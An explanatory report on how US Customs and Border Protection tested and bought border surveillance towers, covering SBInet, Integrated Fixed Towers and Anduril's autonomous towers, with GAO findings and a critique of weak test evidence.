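The operational requirements, from which all the others came, were also weak. In November 2007 an internal DHS review had found 19 of them incomplete, unachievable, unaffordable or impossible to verify. One called for complete coverage of the border, which nobody could define. Twelve of the 19 applied to Block 1, and two years later 11 of those were unchanged and the other had been edited only slightly. About 15 percent of the component requirements depended on them.

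Program officials said they had planned to resolve these problems through testing, but the vague wording led testers to disagree with the people who wrote the procedures about what a requirement meant. The testers then rewrote the steps to fit their own reading. The program office also sometimes marked a broad requirement as met before anyone had confirmed the detailed ones beneath it, as it had with four of the eight in GAO's sample.

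### The explanations and the department's replies

Program officials blamed time pressure for much of this. They had too few people and too little time to review Boeing's documents, and they skipped some of the rehearsals that should have exposed mistakes in the procedures. They also said that neither the master test plan nor the orders to Boeing set out what a good test plan should contain, so reviewers relied on their own experience.

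The program office was responsible for supplying the missing guidance. Poor planning also caused some of the time pressure. GAO found that the master schedule left out 71 of the 125 activities in the program's own work breakdown, including some testing. Boeing maintained the schedule with tools that could not include work it was not contracted to do.

Skipping rehearsals may not have saved much time. A tracking system that nobody had tried in rehearsal failed during a system qualification test, and Boeing had to repeat the test. Between December 2008 and November 2009, the planned acceptance date slipped by four months at Tucson and seven at Ajo.

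In a letter printed with GAO's January 2010 report, DHS called the draft's findings factually sound overall and agreed with three of the four recommendations. It agreed only in part with the first because it wanted to put the new criteria for test documents in other plans rather than in the master test plan. GAO did not object to that. DHS also defended its approach, writing that the testing "has proven to be successful in identifying component and system deficiencies" and that Boeing's repairs would be retested before acceptance.

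In May 2010, GAO made 12 more recommendations, mainly about limiting spending on SBInet until DHS could justify it. DHS agreed with 10 and partly agreed with the other two. It said it had frozen funding beyond Tucson and Ajo until it finished the program reassessment that Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano had ordered in January.

### The Army's operational test

On February 6, 2010, the program office gave the Tucson site to the Border Patrol for use at night, Biesecker reported in the trade newsletter Defense Daily. Technical faults had delayed the operational test until September. The early use gave agents experience, but it also meant they were depending on a system whose value in the field nobody had yet measured.

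The Army Test and Evaluation Command tested the Tucson site in October and November 2010 and reported on March 29, 2011. It rated SBInet "effective with limitations" but "not operationally suitable", according to GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology* (2011). The system's ability to detect, identify and classify items of interest fell below the initial benchmarks for acceptance. It is unclear whether those benchmarks were the 95 percent thresholds or the lower ones.

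The Army attributed much of the trouble to a "terrain/technology mismatch". Hills and weather degraded the radar, which produced an average of 26,000 hits a day, about one every three seconds. Thousands of these were unrelated to any item of interest. The software could not filter out enough of the irrelevant hits, and operators had no standard procedure for handling the rest and had not been trained to use the filtering tools.

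The rating for suitability rested on the system's low reliability. Boeing's maintenance figures showed the two sites working more than 96 percent of the time during one week in January 2011, well above the 85 percent threshold, but a system can be available that often and still be unreliable. One that needs a 20-minute restart three times a day is available about 96 percent of the time, yet an operator may lose track of a group at each restart. CBP said that many of the failures the Army counted were routine restarts, and that coming improvements would address them. One week of availability data is also weak evidence, and Boeing's own logistics manager said that a conclusion would need a full year.

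Agents rated SBInet much more highly than the Army did. Operators and field agents who filled in questionnaires said it significantly improved their safety and their awareness of what was happening around them. Border Patrol officials told GAO it was considerably better than what they had before. But the Army found that SBInet changed the number of people agents intercepted only slightly, and that it did not significantly reduce the need for traditional fieldwork.

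These findings are compatible because the agents and the Army were judging different things. Agents compared SBInet with older equipment, or with nothing, and valued what it showed them, but they could not easily judge what it missed. Their point about safety holds even if the number of arrests does not change, since it helps an agent to know how many people are ahead in the dark.

CBP replied to the Army that operators had learned what caused the false hits and were coping better. That may be right, and would be a reason to repeat the test with experienced operators. CBP at first told GAO it would plan no corrections because the department had already cancelled the program. In August 2011, after GAO asked about the rules on reviewing systems in use, CBP said the Border Patrol was considering a plan.

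The test covered one site in two autumn months, so it missed southern Arizona's summer storms, even though the radar was known to perform poorly in bad weather. It also could not show how the equipment would age. If smugglers move their routes away from the towers, a test there may record fewer crossings without showing where the people went.

### The cancellation

Napolitano halted deployment beyond Tucson and Ajo in March 2010 and ended the program in January 2011. She said that SBInet did not meet current standards for viability and cost-effectiveness and was not suitable for the entire southwest border. DHS had spent nearly $1 billion in about five years and had systems on 53 miles of border.

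The two sites had 15 towers with radar and cameras and 10 communications towers. CBP kept them running at a cost of up to $1.5 million a month. For the rest of Arizona, it planned a mix of equipment, including a simpler design called Integrated Fixed Towers.

The Army's results arrived too late to inform Napolitano's decision. DHS said that she had relied on an analysis of costs and alternatives, the views of the Border Patrol and the Army's series of tests. But the Army did not brief the department on its first results until March 2, 2011, according to *Border Security*, Stana's (2011) testimony to a House subcommittee. Napolitano said in her announcement that it was too early to quantify the system's effectiveness. By the time of the briefing, the administration had also asked Congress for $242 million for the first of the new fixed towers, which officials acknowledged would do essentially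 the same job as SBInet's. DHS disputed Stana's view that the Army's analysis could have informed that choice.

### Did the tests fail, or did officials ignore them?

As the department said, its tests found faults. There were more than a thousand, and they led the review board to stop work at Tucson in February 2009. A year and a half before the Army started work, the eight-day assessment by agents, one of the smallest tests, showed that the cameras and the laser fell far short of their requirements.

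The qualification tests were much less useful for showing that the system met its requirements than for finding faults. Engineers can repair a fault even if the test that found it was badly run. But a pass is evidence only if the system could have failed, and the changes made during the tests left that in doubt.

Officials responded to the test results, but they did not make installation depend on a retest. When the radar reached half its required range, the program prepared an exception to the requirement. In May 2009, the board heard that the problem of false radar hits in bad weather had been fixed or worked around, and it let installation continue. Eighteen months later, the Army was counting thousands of extraneous hits a day. A retest in wind and rain in the hills around Tucson, with a limit on false hits and a rule that exceeding it would stop installation, would have given the board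 firmer evidence than the program's assurance.

CBP could have gathered some of this evidence even earlier. The radars and cameras were commercial products, so it could have measured their range in the Arizona hills before ordering the towers. Instead, it relied on Boeing's informal checks of the manufacturers' descriptions, with no government witness present.

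## Integrated Fixed Towers and the limited user test

For its next tower program, Integrated Fixed Towers, CBP required companies to demonstrate their equipment before it chose a supplier. The program was the largest of seven purchases in the Arizona Border Surveillance Technology Plan, which replaced SBInet in 2011. In June 2013 CBP estimated the towers' lifetime cost at about $961 million, out of $1.39 billion for the whole plan. The towers work much like SBInet's, with an operator in a command center using cameras to identify what the radar detects.

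### Buying what already exists

Stana told Congress in March 2011 that Napolitano did not want to buy the new equipment through Boeing's contract and had said DHS would ask for competitive bids. CBP also decided to buy "nondevelopmental" systems, which need no further engineering before delivery, and preferred commercial products.

There was a good argument for this. Much of the trouble with Project 28 and SBInet came from building a new system, with software that could not handle the data and parts that nobody had run together. A company that sells a working tower has already done that development work, and its other customers know how the tower performs. The buyer can watch it operate before signing a contract, while it can still easily walk away. Testing takes time and money, and a buyer who tests a finished product as if it were a prototype gives up part of the saving.

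The argument applies mainly to development risk. Even a finished tower has to work with the Border Patrol's communications and command centers. A radar that performs well on a flat border may detect little in Arizona's canyons, and a display that suits soldiers may not suit a Border Patrol operator on a night shift. Upkeep is also a risk, because a tower that works when purchased still needs repairs and funding for years.

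Other purchases under the same plan ran into several of these problems, according to GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology Plan* (2014). CBP ordered trucks carrying radar and cameras from two contractors and tested them while it could still reject them. It rejected 13 of the first contractor's 33 trucks because of cracks where the equipment was welded to the vehicle, then accepted them after repairs. The second contractor's two trucks failed repeated field tests, and CBP ended that contract in July 2013. CBP also bought 15 portable radar sets through an existing Defense Department contract, but the Border Patrol decided that they did not meet its requirements only after agents had used them.

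### How CBP chose a supplier

CBP asked for bids in April 2012. It listed the capabilities it wanted in order of importance, with the key performance parameters at the top. The list included video clear enough to show whether a person was openly carrying a rifle, at a threshold distance of one mile and a target distance of three. CBP acknowledged that there might be no existing product with every capability. It had not allowed for this when it set the requirements for SBInet, and it later waived many that the equipment did not meet.

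CBP judged the bids on price and five other factors that together counted for significantly more. The most important were how well the system suited its operators and how ready it was to deploy. Fourteen companies bid, and CBP kept seven in the competition and required each to demonstrate its system to government observers. CBP had told bidders that the demonstration might become the most important evidence for their claims.

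In February 2014 CBP awarded EFW, a Texas subsidiary of the Israeli defense company Elbit Systems, a $145 million fixed-price contract for the towers and seven years of operations and maintenance. The official who chose EFW wrote that the other systems would need either more attention from agents or more development to match Elbit's.

### Raytheon's protest

A company that loses a federal competition can protest to GAO, which examines whether the agency had a reasonable basis for its choice and followed its own criteria. Raytheon, an American defense company that had offered a lower price, protested, and GAO ruled in its favor in July 2014 because of three errors in the evaluation (*Raytheon Company*, 2014).

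CBP had credited Elbit with a unique strength for a feature that sharpened its infrared pictures, but could not explain why the feature was better than Raytheon's higher-resolution camera, which had its own image enhancement. CBP had also praised Elbit for reducing clutter on the operator's screen, but its records did not clearly support this, and its evaluators had credited Raytheon's display with a way to "de-clutter" the screen. CBP had also counted contracts performed by another Elbit company as EFW's own, without evidence that the other company would do any of the work.

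GAO rejected some of Raytheon's other arguments. It accepted CBP's preference for Elbit's ability to detect motion while the camera was turning, which Raytheon's proposal had not clearly offered.

In its ruling, GAO also pointed to weaknesses in the demonstrations. Different teams had watched each company's demonstration, so no observer could compare the two systems directly. Raytheon complained that it had demonstrated its cameras in especially poor weather, and the observers' reports gave some support to this. CBP had required every bidder to submit results from a computer model that predicts how well an infrared camera performs under set conditions, but GAO found no sign in records made at the time that CBP had considered those results.

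The demonstrations were still useful for finding out which companies had a working system, but much less useful for ranking two good ones. A difference in the picture could have come from the weather or the observer as easily as from the camera. Testers could have reduced this uncertainty by having one team watch both systems track the same people on the same ground in similar weather.

GAO recommended that CBP evaluate the proposals again. CBP did so and gave the contract back to EFW on August 27, according to Homeland Security Today. The dispute had stopped work, and EFW did not start at the sites until fiscal year 2015.

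### One site for thirty days

DHS approved the towers for full production in March 2012, two years before CBP had a supplier. In June 2012 the department made the approval conditional on its test director accepting a test plan, but not on the test results.

CBP's draft plan of that month did not include a thorough operational test, because CBP was buying an existing system. The Border Patrol objected and asked for rigorous testing so agents could become familiar with the towers and gain confidence in them. After more than a year of discussion, the test director approved a compromise in November 2013. CBP would run only a limited user test, for 30 days at the Nogales station, to find out how the towers contributed to the mission.

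GAO objected that the limited user test fell short of the department's own guidance. The guidance called for an operational test before a decision on full production, even for off-the-shelf systems, under the conditions in which agents would use them. An operational test measures how well and how reliably a system works, while a test of "mission contribution" assesses whether agents find it useful. At the time, CBP planned towers at 50 places across southern Arizona, where terrain and weather vary. The test director told GAO that a test on a clear, warm day at one site would not show how the towers performed in rain, wind, snow or lightning, and that results from Nogales might not hold in Tucson. GAO recommended that CBP test the towers more thoroughly before full production.

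DHS refused, saying it had based its strategy on market surveys, on watching other customers use such systems in the field, and on the companies' demonstrations. It argued that no rule required an extensive formal test and that adding one would take away the benefit of buying an existing product. It also said the planned trial would supply "much, if not all, of the insight" that GAO wanted, and that the Border Patrol would decide whether the first system was ready before CBP deployed more. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Mark Borkowski, the CBP official in charge of buying the technology, told members of Congress the demonstrations had been "very impressive".

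FCW's *Agencies at odds over border tech* (2014) reported that Rebecca Gambler, who led GAO's review, told a House hearing that the plans did not make clear how CBP would ensure that the deployed towers met the Border Patrol's needs.

DHS was right that a finished product needs less testing than a new one, and GAO accepted that the agency had to weigh the cost of a test against its benefits. But most of the department's evidence came from other places. Use by foreign or military customers is weak evidence of performance in Arizona unless their terrain and targets were similar, and the Army had just found that terrain was a main cause of SBInet's poor results. CBP could have answered the objection without testing at all 50 sites. A second trial in different terrain and a third during the summer storms would have covered the largest gaps.

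CBP never changed the plan. In November 2017 it told GAO that it still disagreed, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

### The Nogales test and acceptance

The first seven towers went up around Nogales. They were about 80 feet tall and ran on solar power, according to the Arizona Daily Star. CBP ran the acceptance test in July 2015, and its officials later told GAO that the system had met all three key performance parameters: a minimum range for detection, a minimum range for identification, and the share of time the system had to work as intended.

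The July test also turned up problems with the cameras and the operators' displays. GAO (2017) reported that CBP postponed acceptance so the contractor could address them, which delayed the limited user test by two months. Withholding acceptance over known faults was a better use of the government's leverage than CBP's conditional acceptance of Project 28. But the sequence suggests that CBP accepted the Nogales system before the user test, as it had planned to do with SBInet.

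The program's independent test agent ran the user test in October and November 2015. The Army had tested SBInet in the same months five years earlier, and both tests missed the summer storms.

In April 2016, the independent testers listed five operational deficiencies and recommended 11 actions. The video was not good enough, and operators could not consistently identify possible border entries with the system. GAO wrote that the towers met two of their three key performance parameters and missed the one for identification range.

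CBP rejected this, saying that nothing in the test report showed the towers had failed any parameter. GAO replied that the testers could not determine from the data whether the system met the identification range. Both statements can be true when a test has few usable trials. Suppose testers manage only five at the required distance, and the operator identifies the target each time. A camera that succeeds only 70 percent of the time would produce that result about one time in six (0.7 to the fifth power is 0.17), so a test with no failures would still be weak evidence that the system meets the requirement. The acceptance test in July may have been more controlled, which would explain how the system could pass then and leave doubts in November.

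In June 2016 the program manager wrote that he disagreed with four of the five deficiencies and one of the 11 recommended actions, and the Border Patrol's leaders agreed with him. CBP did not formally waive the identification requirement because it believed the system had met it. CBP then worked with the contractor on six of the actions, including better cameras. The Border Patrol was responsible for the other five.

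The test director's office could have settled the disagreement, but it decided not to make a formal assessment because DHS had already authorized full deployment. One of its officials who had watched the test told GAO he had concerns about how the testers collected the data. He did not think the results were useful for judging the system's effectiveness, suitability, cybersecurity or contribution to the mission. His criticism weakens both the testers' list of deficiencies and any claim that the towers had passed.

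Congress also required the Border Patrol to certify to the appropriations committees that the Nogales towers met the program's operational requirements before CBP could deploy more. The Border Patrol did so in March 2016, a month before the testers reported. It may already have known the main results, since the test had ended four months earlier, but the committees did not yet have the report they needed to question the certification.

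The program did not declare a performance breach. According to Homeland Security Today, GAO found that several DHS programs had missed key performance parameters without reporting a breach, and that the department's policy was unclear about what counted as one.

### Tucson, Ajo and the other sites

Certification allowed CBP to deploy towers in the remaining areas. In January 2015 the Border Patrol had dropped a planned expansion near Yuma and decided to replace the 15 SBInet towers at Tucson and Ajo instead, which brought the planned total to 53 towers in six areas. By October 2017 CBP had finished Nogales and Douglas, 15 towers in all, according to GAO's *Southwest Border Technology* (2017). Some of the planned towers were to stand on tribal land, and tribal leaders had not yet approved the towers or an access road.

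Crews finished installing the later towers, at Tucson and Ajo, in late fall for system acceptance testing, and the towers then went into operation, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Deploys Additional Sensor Towers to Replace Legacy SBINet Systems*. The approved test plan required a user test only at Nogales, though the program manager had told GAO in January 2017 that he planned further testing and was discussing its scope with the test director's office.

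The user test at a single site, Nogales, was a poor guide to Ajo, where conditions were very different and the towers may well have done better. An analysis for DHS found that fixed towers could work well in sparse vegetation on flat or rolling ground, such as around Ajo. Border Patrol officials told GAO that the radar might not suit towns, where people crossing illegally can blend in with ordinary traffic. They preferred a system that relies on cameras around the Nogales port of entry.

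Testers could have learned much more in Tucson by repeating the Army's 2010 test of SBInet with the new towers on the same ground, which would have let them compare the two systems directly.

### Why the towers fared better than SBInet

On cost and speed, the new program did far better.

| | SBInet | Integrated Fixed Towers |
|---|---|---|
| Border covered | 53 miles | About 200 miles |
| Cost | Nearly $1 billion spent | $341 million to acquire, $749 million over its lifetime (2017 estimates) |
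| Cost per mile | About $19 million | About $1.7 million to acquire, $3.7 million over its lifetime |
| From contract to first use or acceptance test | 41 months | 17 months |
| Independent test | Army: not operationally suitable | Identification range not shown, data disputed |

The cost figures are only roughly comparable. SBInet's billion dollars paid for development as well as towers, while earlier customers had presumably paid much of Elbit's development cost. The 200-mile figure comes from Defense Daily's report on Tucson and Ajo, but the 2017 estimates cover all six areas. Still, even the lifetime cost per mile of the Integrated Fixed Towers is about a fifth of what DHS spent per mile on SBInet.

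The speed is less impressive when measured from CBP's request for bids. CBP took 39 months to get from there to the Nogales acceptance test, nearly as long as Boeing took to get SBInet into agents' hands. The delay had moved from engineering to procurement, where it cost much less. The whole program also slipped by five years, to 2020, which CBP blamed mainly on a shortage of funds.

The Border Patrol was already operating the Nogales towers before CBP accepted them, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Nears Acceptance of First Elbit IFT System*, and SBInet's towers stayed in service until they were replaced. No one knows how many arrests the towers contributed to. Agents had to record which equipment had helped with each arrest, but from June to September 2016, agents in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas credited fixed towers nearly 500 times, although the valley had none. Better use of the towers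 may well have led to more arrests, but these records are too unreliable to show it.

Most of the improvement probably came from mature equipment. SBInet's testers logged more than a thousand defects because Boeing was still developing the system they were testing. Elbit brought a radar, cameras and software that already worked together, and its problems at Nogales were few enough for it to address in two months. The fixed price also helped, since CBP was not paying for each repair, but Project 28 had a fixed price too and failed.

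Testing helped to some extent, mostly before CBP accepted the towers. The demonstrations kept out companies whose systems were not ready, and the July acceptance test caught faults while CBP could still refuse the towers. The limited user test had much less influence. DHS had approved production before it began, and the Border Patrol certified the towers before the test report appeared. The test's main practical result was a list of improvements, some of which CBP adopted.

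The modest requirements also made success easier. Two of SBInet's key performance parameters set the share of items of interest that the system had to detect and identify. As GAO describes them, the new towers' parameters set ranges and working time instead, so a tower could meet them and still miss many of the people who crossed, or flood its operators with false alarms. CBP had a sensible reason to ask only for what the market could deliver, but it also dropped the detection and identification requirements on which SBInet had performed poorly.

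No 30-day trial could test upkeep. CBP later merged these towers into a larger program that expected to fall short of its operating and support needs by 23 percent in fiscal year 2024 and 36 percent in 2025, according to GAO figures cited by Tuccille (2024) in *One-Third of Expensive Border Surveillance Towers Don't Work*.

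## Anduril's autonomous towers, from pilot to program of record

While contractors were still installing the Integrated Fixed Towers, CBP began buying a smaller tower whose software does much of an operator's work. The maker is Anduril Industries, a California defense company that Oculus founder Palmer Luckey started with others in 2017. CBP calls the tower the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, and Anduril calls it the Sentry. The standard model is 33 feet tall and runs on solar power. *‘A $10-Million Scarecrow’* (Phippen, 2021) reports that a few trucks can carry one to a site, where a crew can put it up in a couple of hours.

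CBP wanted automatic alerts because people are bad at watching empty land. In 2006 the governor of Texas spent $5 million on border cameras that streamed to a public website, and visits to the site dropped steadily, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026). In January 2024 CBP told contractors that Border Patrol agents missed too many crossings because they spent long shifts in front of computers, The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* reported.

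### From radar echo to alert

The tower's radar detects moving objects by their radio echoes. CBP gave the range as 1.5 miles for a person and at least 2.5 miles for a vehicle in its budget request for fiscal year 2021, Defense Daily reported. On flat ground, 1.5 miles in every direction covers about seven square miles, but ridges and streambeds can hide much of that. Rain and blowing brush can cause false detections, as they did in SBInet. Radars that rely on changes in an echo's frequency also have trouble with someone who crawls or walks across the beam, because that movement changes the frequency very little. Testers need people to take different routes at different speeds, in good and bad weather.

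Anduril's demonstration for Phippen in October 2021 was much easier than that. Two employees walked up a trail in short grass half a mile from the tower, and the software drew boxes around them with the label "PERSON 90%". Phippen asked whether they could try the nearby trees. Matt Steckman, Anduril's chief revenue officer, answered that the tower would detect anyone hiding there as soon as they left the trees, which is true only if they leave in view of the tower.

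When the radar detects movement, the software points a camera at it. Zoomed in far enough to show a person, the camera covers only a small area, so it can check one place at a time. If each check takes ten seconds, the camera can check 360 objects an hour, and a herd of cattle on a windy afternoon could produce more detections than that. A border researcher told Phippen that smugglers used decoys to draw SBInet's cameras away from the main group. A Border Patrol agent told him that smugglers were now shining laser pens at Anduril's cameras to blind them. Fog and heat shimmer can also obscure the picture. A test should include several groups at once, the hottest hours of the day, and someone trying to interfere with the camera.

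A machine-learning model then classifies the object as a person, an animal or a vehicle. Such models do best on objects that resemble their training images, so the test needs to include people who are far away, wrapped in blankets or half hidden by brush.

International Business Times reported in *Forget Steel And Concrete, Tech Firm To Build Virtual Wall* that the towers tell people from animals 97 percent of the time. This figure leaves out anyone the radar missed. It can also make alerts sound more reliable than they are. If 40 people and 2,000 animals pass in a day, the radar detects them all, and the model is wrong 3 percent of the time, agents would get about 39 correct alerts and 60 false ones. The "PERSON 90%" label is the model's score for a single object, not a detection rate. Testers can check such scores by counting how many of the objects that scored about 90 percent were people.

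The software next links successive detections into a track, so that agents see one moving person instead of a string of dots. If the person walks behind a hill and reappears, the software may start a second track and count one person twice. If two groups cross paths, it may mix up their tracks. The people in the test should split up, meet, hide for a while and walk from one tower's area into the next.

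Finally, the software sends agents the location and pictures. CBP's program description on HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists audible and visual alerts through a website and a phone app. The towers alert agents in the field directly instead of going through a command center, which speeds up the response, according to the DHS Inspector General's report *CBP Has Improved Southwest Border Technology, but Significant Challenges Remain* (2021). But the alert needs a data connection and an agent who is free to respond. During the 2019 surge in family crossings, more than 60 percent of the agents at McAllen, Texas, were busy with people in custody, and the station's surveillance equipment kept sending alerts that nobody could answer. Testers can find this problem only by running tests with real shifts at normal staffing.

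An agent gets a useful alert only if all five steps work. If each works 95 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the whole chain works about 77 percent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). In practice, failures tend to happen together, since fog or uneven ground can disrupt several steps at once. Testers therefore have to test the whole chain as well as each step.

### The pilots of 2018 and 2019

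Anduril's first trial in Texas took place on a private ranch near the Rio Grande. Will Hurd, then a Republican congressman from the state, introduced the company to the rancher, who let it test a prototype there. The system helped agents catch 55 people in ten weeks, according to CBP figures in a 2018 WIRED story reproduced in VRROOM's *Inside Palmer Luckey’s Bid To Build A Border Wall*.

CBP's innovation team ran the San Diego trial, a government-funded evaluation. It began in early 2018 with four towers, according to Route Fifty's *CBP expands border surveillance tower network* (2020), or five, according to Anduril's own account in ASDNews' *Anduril Deploys 300th Autonomous Surveillance Tower (AST)* (2024). Quartz reported that the trial led to ten interceptions in its first 12 days.

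In 2019 the trials reached the Canadian border in Montana and Vermont and included a cold-weather version of the tower. The Daily Beast reported this at the time, according to 404 Media's *CBP Is Testing Palmer Luckey's AI-Powered Surveillance Towers in the Great Lakes*. The San Diego and Texas sites could not provide snow and cold. 404 Media gave no results for these trials.

By February 2020 CBP had 46 towers along the southwest border, which it then called "innovative towers". CBP's acting head told Congress that the Border Patrol had said it needed them when CBP asked it to rank its technology needs for the 2021 budget, according to Defense Daily's *Border Patrol Prioritizing New AI-Based Sensor Towers, CBP Chief Says*. In July 2020 CBP made the towers a program of record, which Defense Daily's *CBP Makes Autonomous Surveillance Tower a Program of Record* described as a move from research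 and development to a line in the budget. CBP had 60 towers by then and planned to have 200 by 2022.

### What 55 arrests can show

The number of arrests equals the number of people who crossed, times the share of them the tower reported, times the share of those the agents caught. Suppose agents in Texas caught half of the people the tower reported, so that the 55 arrests came from 110 reports. The tower's probability of detection would be 92 percent if 120 people crossed in its view, but 10 percent if 1,100 did. The arrest count is the same in both cases, and CBP gave no count of the people the tower missed. Agents might also have caught some of the 55 without the tower's help.

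The San Diego figure has the same gap. Ten interceptions in 12 days is about 0.8 a day, almost exactly the Texas rate, but the match doesn't show that the towers performed equally well, because the traffic may have been quite different. Neither figure came with a count of false alarms.

The timing of a pilot can also make its results look better. Steckman told a Texas newspaper that detections rise for a few weeks after a tower goes up and then fall, with traffic moving to the east and west of it. A ten-week pilot might record mostly the rise. The later fall could mean that fewer people are crossing, or that they have found a route outside the tower's range. Researchers studying older towers have linked such shifts in route to deaths in the desert.

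CBP could have estimated the missing detection rate during the pilots. It could have sent its own staff across on planned routes and had agents look for footprints on a smooth dirt road behind the tower. If the footprints showed that 40 people had passed and the tower had reported 30 of them, the estimated rate would be 75 percent. The footprint count works only if the agents search the road without knowing what the tower reported.

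According to the announcement in HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry*, more than 350 standard towers have identified hundreds of thousands of crossings. That count is much better evidence that the towers work at all than 55 arrests, but it still gives no probability of detection.

When Phippen asked how CBP judged the towers, the agency listed possible measures, including availability, reliability and "autonomous identification capability". Phippen objected, correctly, that availability and reliability measure sturdiness, but the identification measure could be useful if CBP published results for it. The Inspector General had found that CBP was "not well-equipped" to assess whether its technology was effective, and that the agency had known of the problem since at least 2017.

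No operational test report on Anduril's towers appears to be public. The Army tested SBInet, and independent testers ran the disputed trial of the fixed towers at Nogales. Anduril's autonomous towers far outnumber the towers in either system, but the public evidence for them consists mainly of arrests made during the pilot, company figures and agents' opinions.

### The combined program and its three parameters

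In March 2022 DHS merged four tower programs into one, Integrated Surveillance Towers. The four were Anduril's towers, the Integrated Fixed Towers, and two sets of remote video towers, which have cameras that agents steer from Border Patrol stations. GAO has reviewed the program in each of its annual assessments since.

| GAO assessment | Key performance parameters met | When officials expected a baseline |
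|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2023 | All three, for fixed and remote video towers | Ready for review by September 2022 |
| GAO, 2024 | All three, for fixed and remote video towers | March 2024 |
| GAO, 2025 | All three, for "legacy towers" | March 2025 |
| GAO, 2026 | All three, for "legacy towers" | January 2026 |

All four assessments also report that testing of the parameters for future deployments had not begun. The most recent, from June 2026, mostly describes the program as of September 2025 and records no approved baseline since the program started.

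The three parameters come from a November 2021 requirements document and cover detection, availability and data transmission. It is unclear whether Anduril's towers have met them. The first two assessments list only the older types as having passed. The later phrase "legacy towers" could include Anduril's, because GAO counts them among the four legacy systems. However, GAO reported no new test that would explain the change.

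A parameter listed as met may no longer be met. In the 2025 assessment, GAO listed all three parameters as met, but program officials told GAO that two tower types had recently averaged less than the required 94 percent availability.

None of the three parameters covers classification. The Integrated Fixed Towers had a parameter for identification range, which was in dispute after Nogales. A tower that reported every cow as a person could meet requirements for detection, availability and data transmission. The 2021 document may contain lesser requirements for classification, but failing those would not stop or reopen the program. In 2025 GAO reported that the Common Operating Picture, a separate program to combine data from the Border Patrol's sensors, had a key performance parameter for algorithms that identify people and animals. That program had paused for lack of money before testing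 began, and DHS has since made it a project within the tower program.

CBP officials considered the program to be past event 3, the department's decision on full production, because the older programs had all passed that point by 2021. They said it therefore did not need a master plan for testing. CBP would instead test each vendor's equipment against functional requirements before accepting it. But GAO listed the program among those that had not yet reached the stage, normally before event 3, at which DHS requires an approved baseline. The program therefore had neither a master test plan nor an approved baseline.

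Officials blamed the missing baseline on changes in funding and on "directed procurement" of autonomous towers, which altered the program's costs and schedule. GAO did not say who gave the directions, but Congress had provided money to buy autonomous border technology. In August 2024 DHS barred CBP from buying towers beyond the 175 it had already approved until the program had a baseline. In December 2025 CBP gave Anduril a $363 million contract for more than 200 towers of a new extended-range model, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*. GAO did not explain in its 2026 assessment how this order fit with the ban.

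The program's planned size has grown from 350 towers to about 2,300. CBP has just over 800 in the field, and officials said the other 1,497 would be long-range autonomous towers on coasts and at sea. CBP says it will buy no capabilities beyond those of existing models, which may be accurate, since Anduril already makes a maritime version. But a tower's record in the desert is weak evidence of how it will perform over water, where waves move constantly and the targets are boats.

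### Software that changes after acceptance

As an example of how the towers improve, Steckman told Phippen that cyclists kept setting off alerts at one place on the border. Anduril's engineers spent a week training the software to tell cyclists from migrants and then sent an update to the towers. This was far quicker than the repairs to SBInet's radar, which held up retests for months.

The same example shows why an update needs a test. A model can learn what a person on a bicycle looks like, but it cannot learn from the picture whether that person crossed the border illegally. If the update stopped alerts for cyclists, a smuggler could ride past the tower. The update might also have made the model worse at recognizing someone pushing a cart.

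A small loss of accuracy is hard to notice. Suppose the old version detects 95 percent of people and the new one 92 percent. In a trial with 100 walkers, testers would expect five misses from the old version and eight from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, they would need roughly 1,000 walkers for each version. Running both versions on the same recorded pictures is much cheaper and needs fewer cases. But the recordings include only what the camera captured, so this method tests the classifier and cannot reveal people the radar missed. GAO's descriptions of the program's testing cover qualification, acceptance and links to other software, but do not mention repeat tests after an update.

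CBP also keeps pictures from the field to train the software. In a privacy document that EFF quoted in April 2026, CBP gave a possible 30-day limit for keeping imagery but said of the training data that "these records should not be deleted." CBP said in 2020 that it would work out a deletion schedule with the National Archives, but when EFF asked for records of those discussions, the Archives said it had none.

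EFF objects that the public is paying to have its own data improve a company's product. Keeping some pictures may be reasonable, since engineers need examples of past errors to fix them and investigators may need to find out why a tower missed someone. But keeping them can also spoil later tests. If pictures from a test site go into the training data, the software will probably do better there than at new sites, so testers need sites and recordings that the vendor has not had access to.

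Acceptance tests could also cover privacy requirements. CBP wants to put an Anduril tower 1.5 miles inland in San Clemente, California, to watch for boats. It told the city that it would set the tower to avoid scanning homes, but refused to promise this in a contract because agents might need to follow smugglers through a neighborhood. Testers could walk through the excluded streets, check what the tower records, and repeat the check after each update. At present, though, they would have few written rules to test against. GAO found in 2024 that CBP's privacy policies for its towers, tethered balloons and ground sensors did not address any of the six key protections it examined. That finding concerns written policies and is not evidence of misuse.

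### Buying first or testing first

There is a good case for buying quickly. Anduril developed the tower with its own money, so a failure would have cost taxpayers little, whereas the government paid for most of SBInet's development. In its 2021 budget request, CBP planned to pay about $930,000 per tower, and it can move any tower that turns out to be in the wrong place. Senior agents told the Inspector General that the towers had improved their surveillance. During a long test, agents watching screens would also keep missing people. Software changes so fast that the results of a year-long test may apply to a version nobody uses.

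However, a vendor that pays for development also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Agents are good judges of whether an alert is useful, but they cannot see the people the system misses, as the Army's test of SBInet showed. Mistakes are also less serious when there are few towers. CBP can easily move or scrap four towers, but a flaw in software used by hundreds of towers affects all of them at once.

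On this evidence, the first 60 towers were a reasonable purchase. Field use can replace a formal test if someone records what the equipment misses, but CBP had no standard process for measuring whether its technology worked, so it learned much less from each new batch than it could have. A proper test need not have delayed the program. More than two years passed between the first San Diego towers and program of record status, and the TSA's operational tests take only weeks.

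Cost is a poor reason to skip a test at the program's present scale. CBP's April 2026 spending plan set aside $1.297 billion for towers (CBP, 2026). One percent of that, about $13 million, would pay for many tests in which people walk through ravines at night.

CBP has begun some testing of its own. FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* reports that CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told lawmakers in spring 2026 that four vendors had passed an "autonomy test" and that a second round would follow in a month or two. He said agents and outside validators take part. A 2025 law had already made testing a condition of new funding. Outside validators are a clear improvement on a vendor's demonstration in short grass, but the article gives no pass mark, scores or test conditions, and CBP had by then already ordered the extended-range towers.

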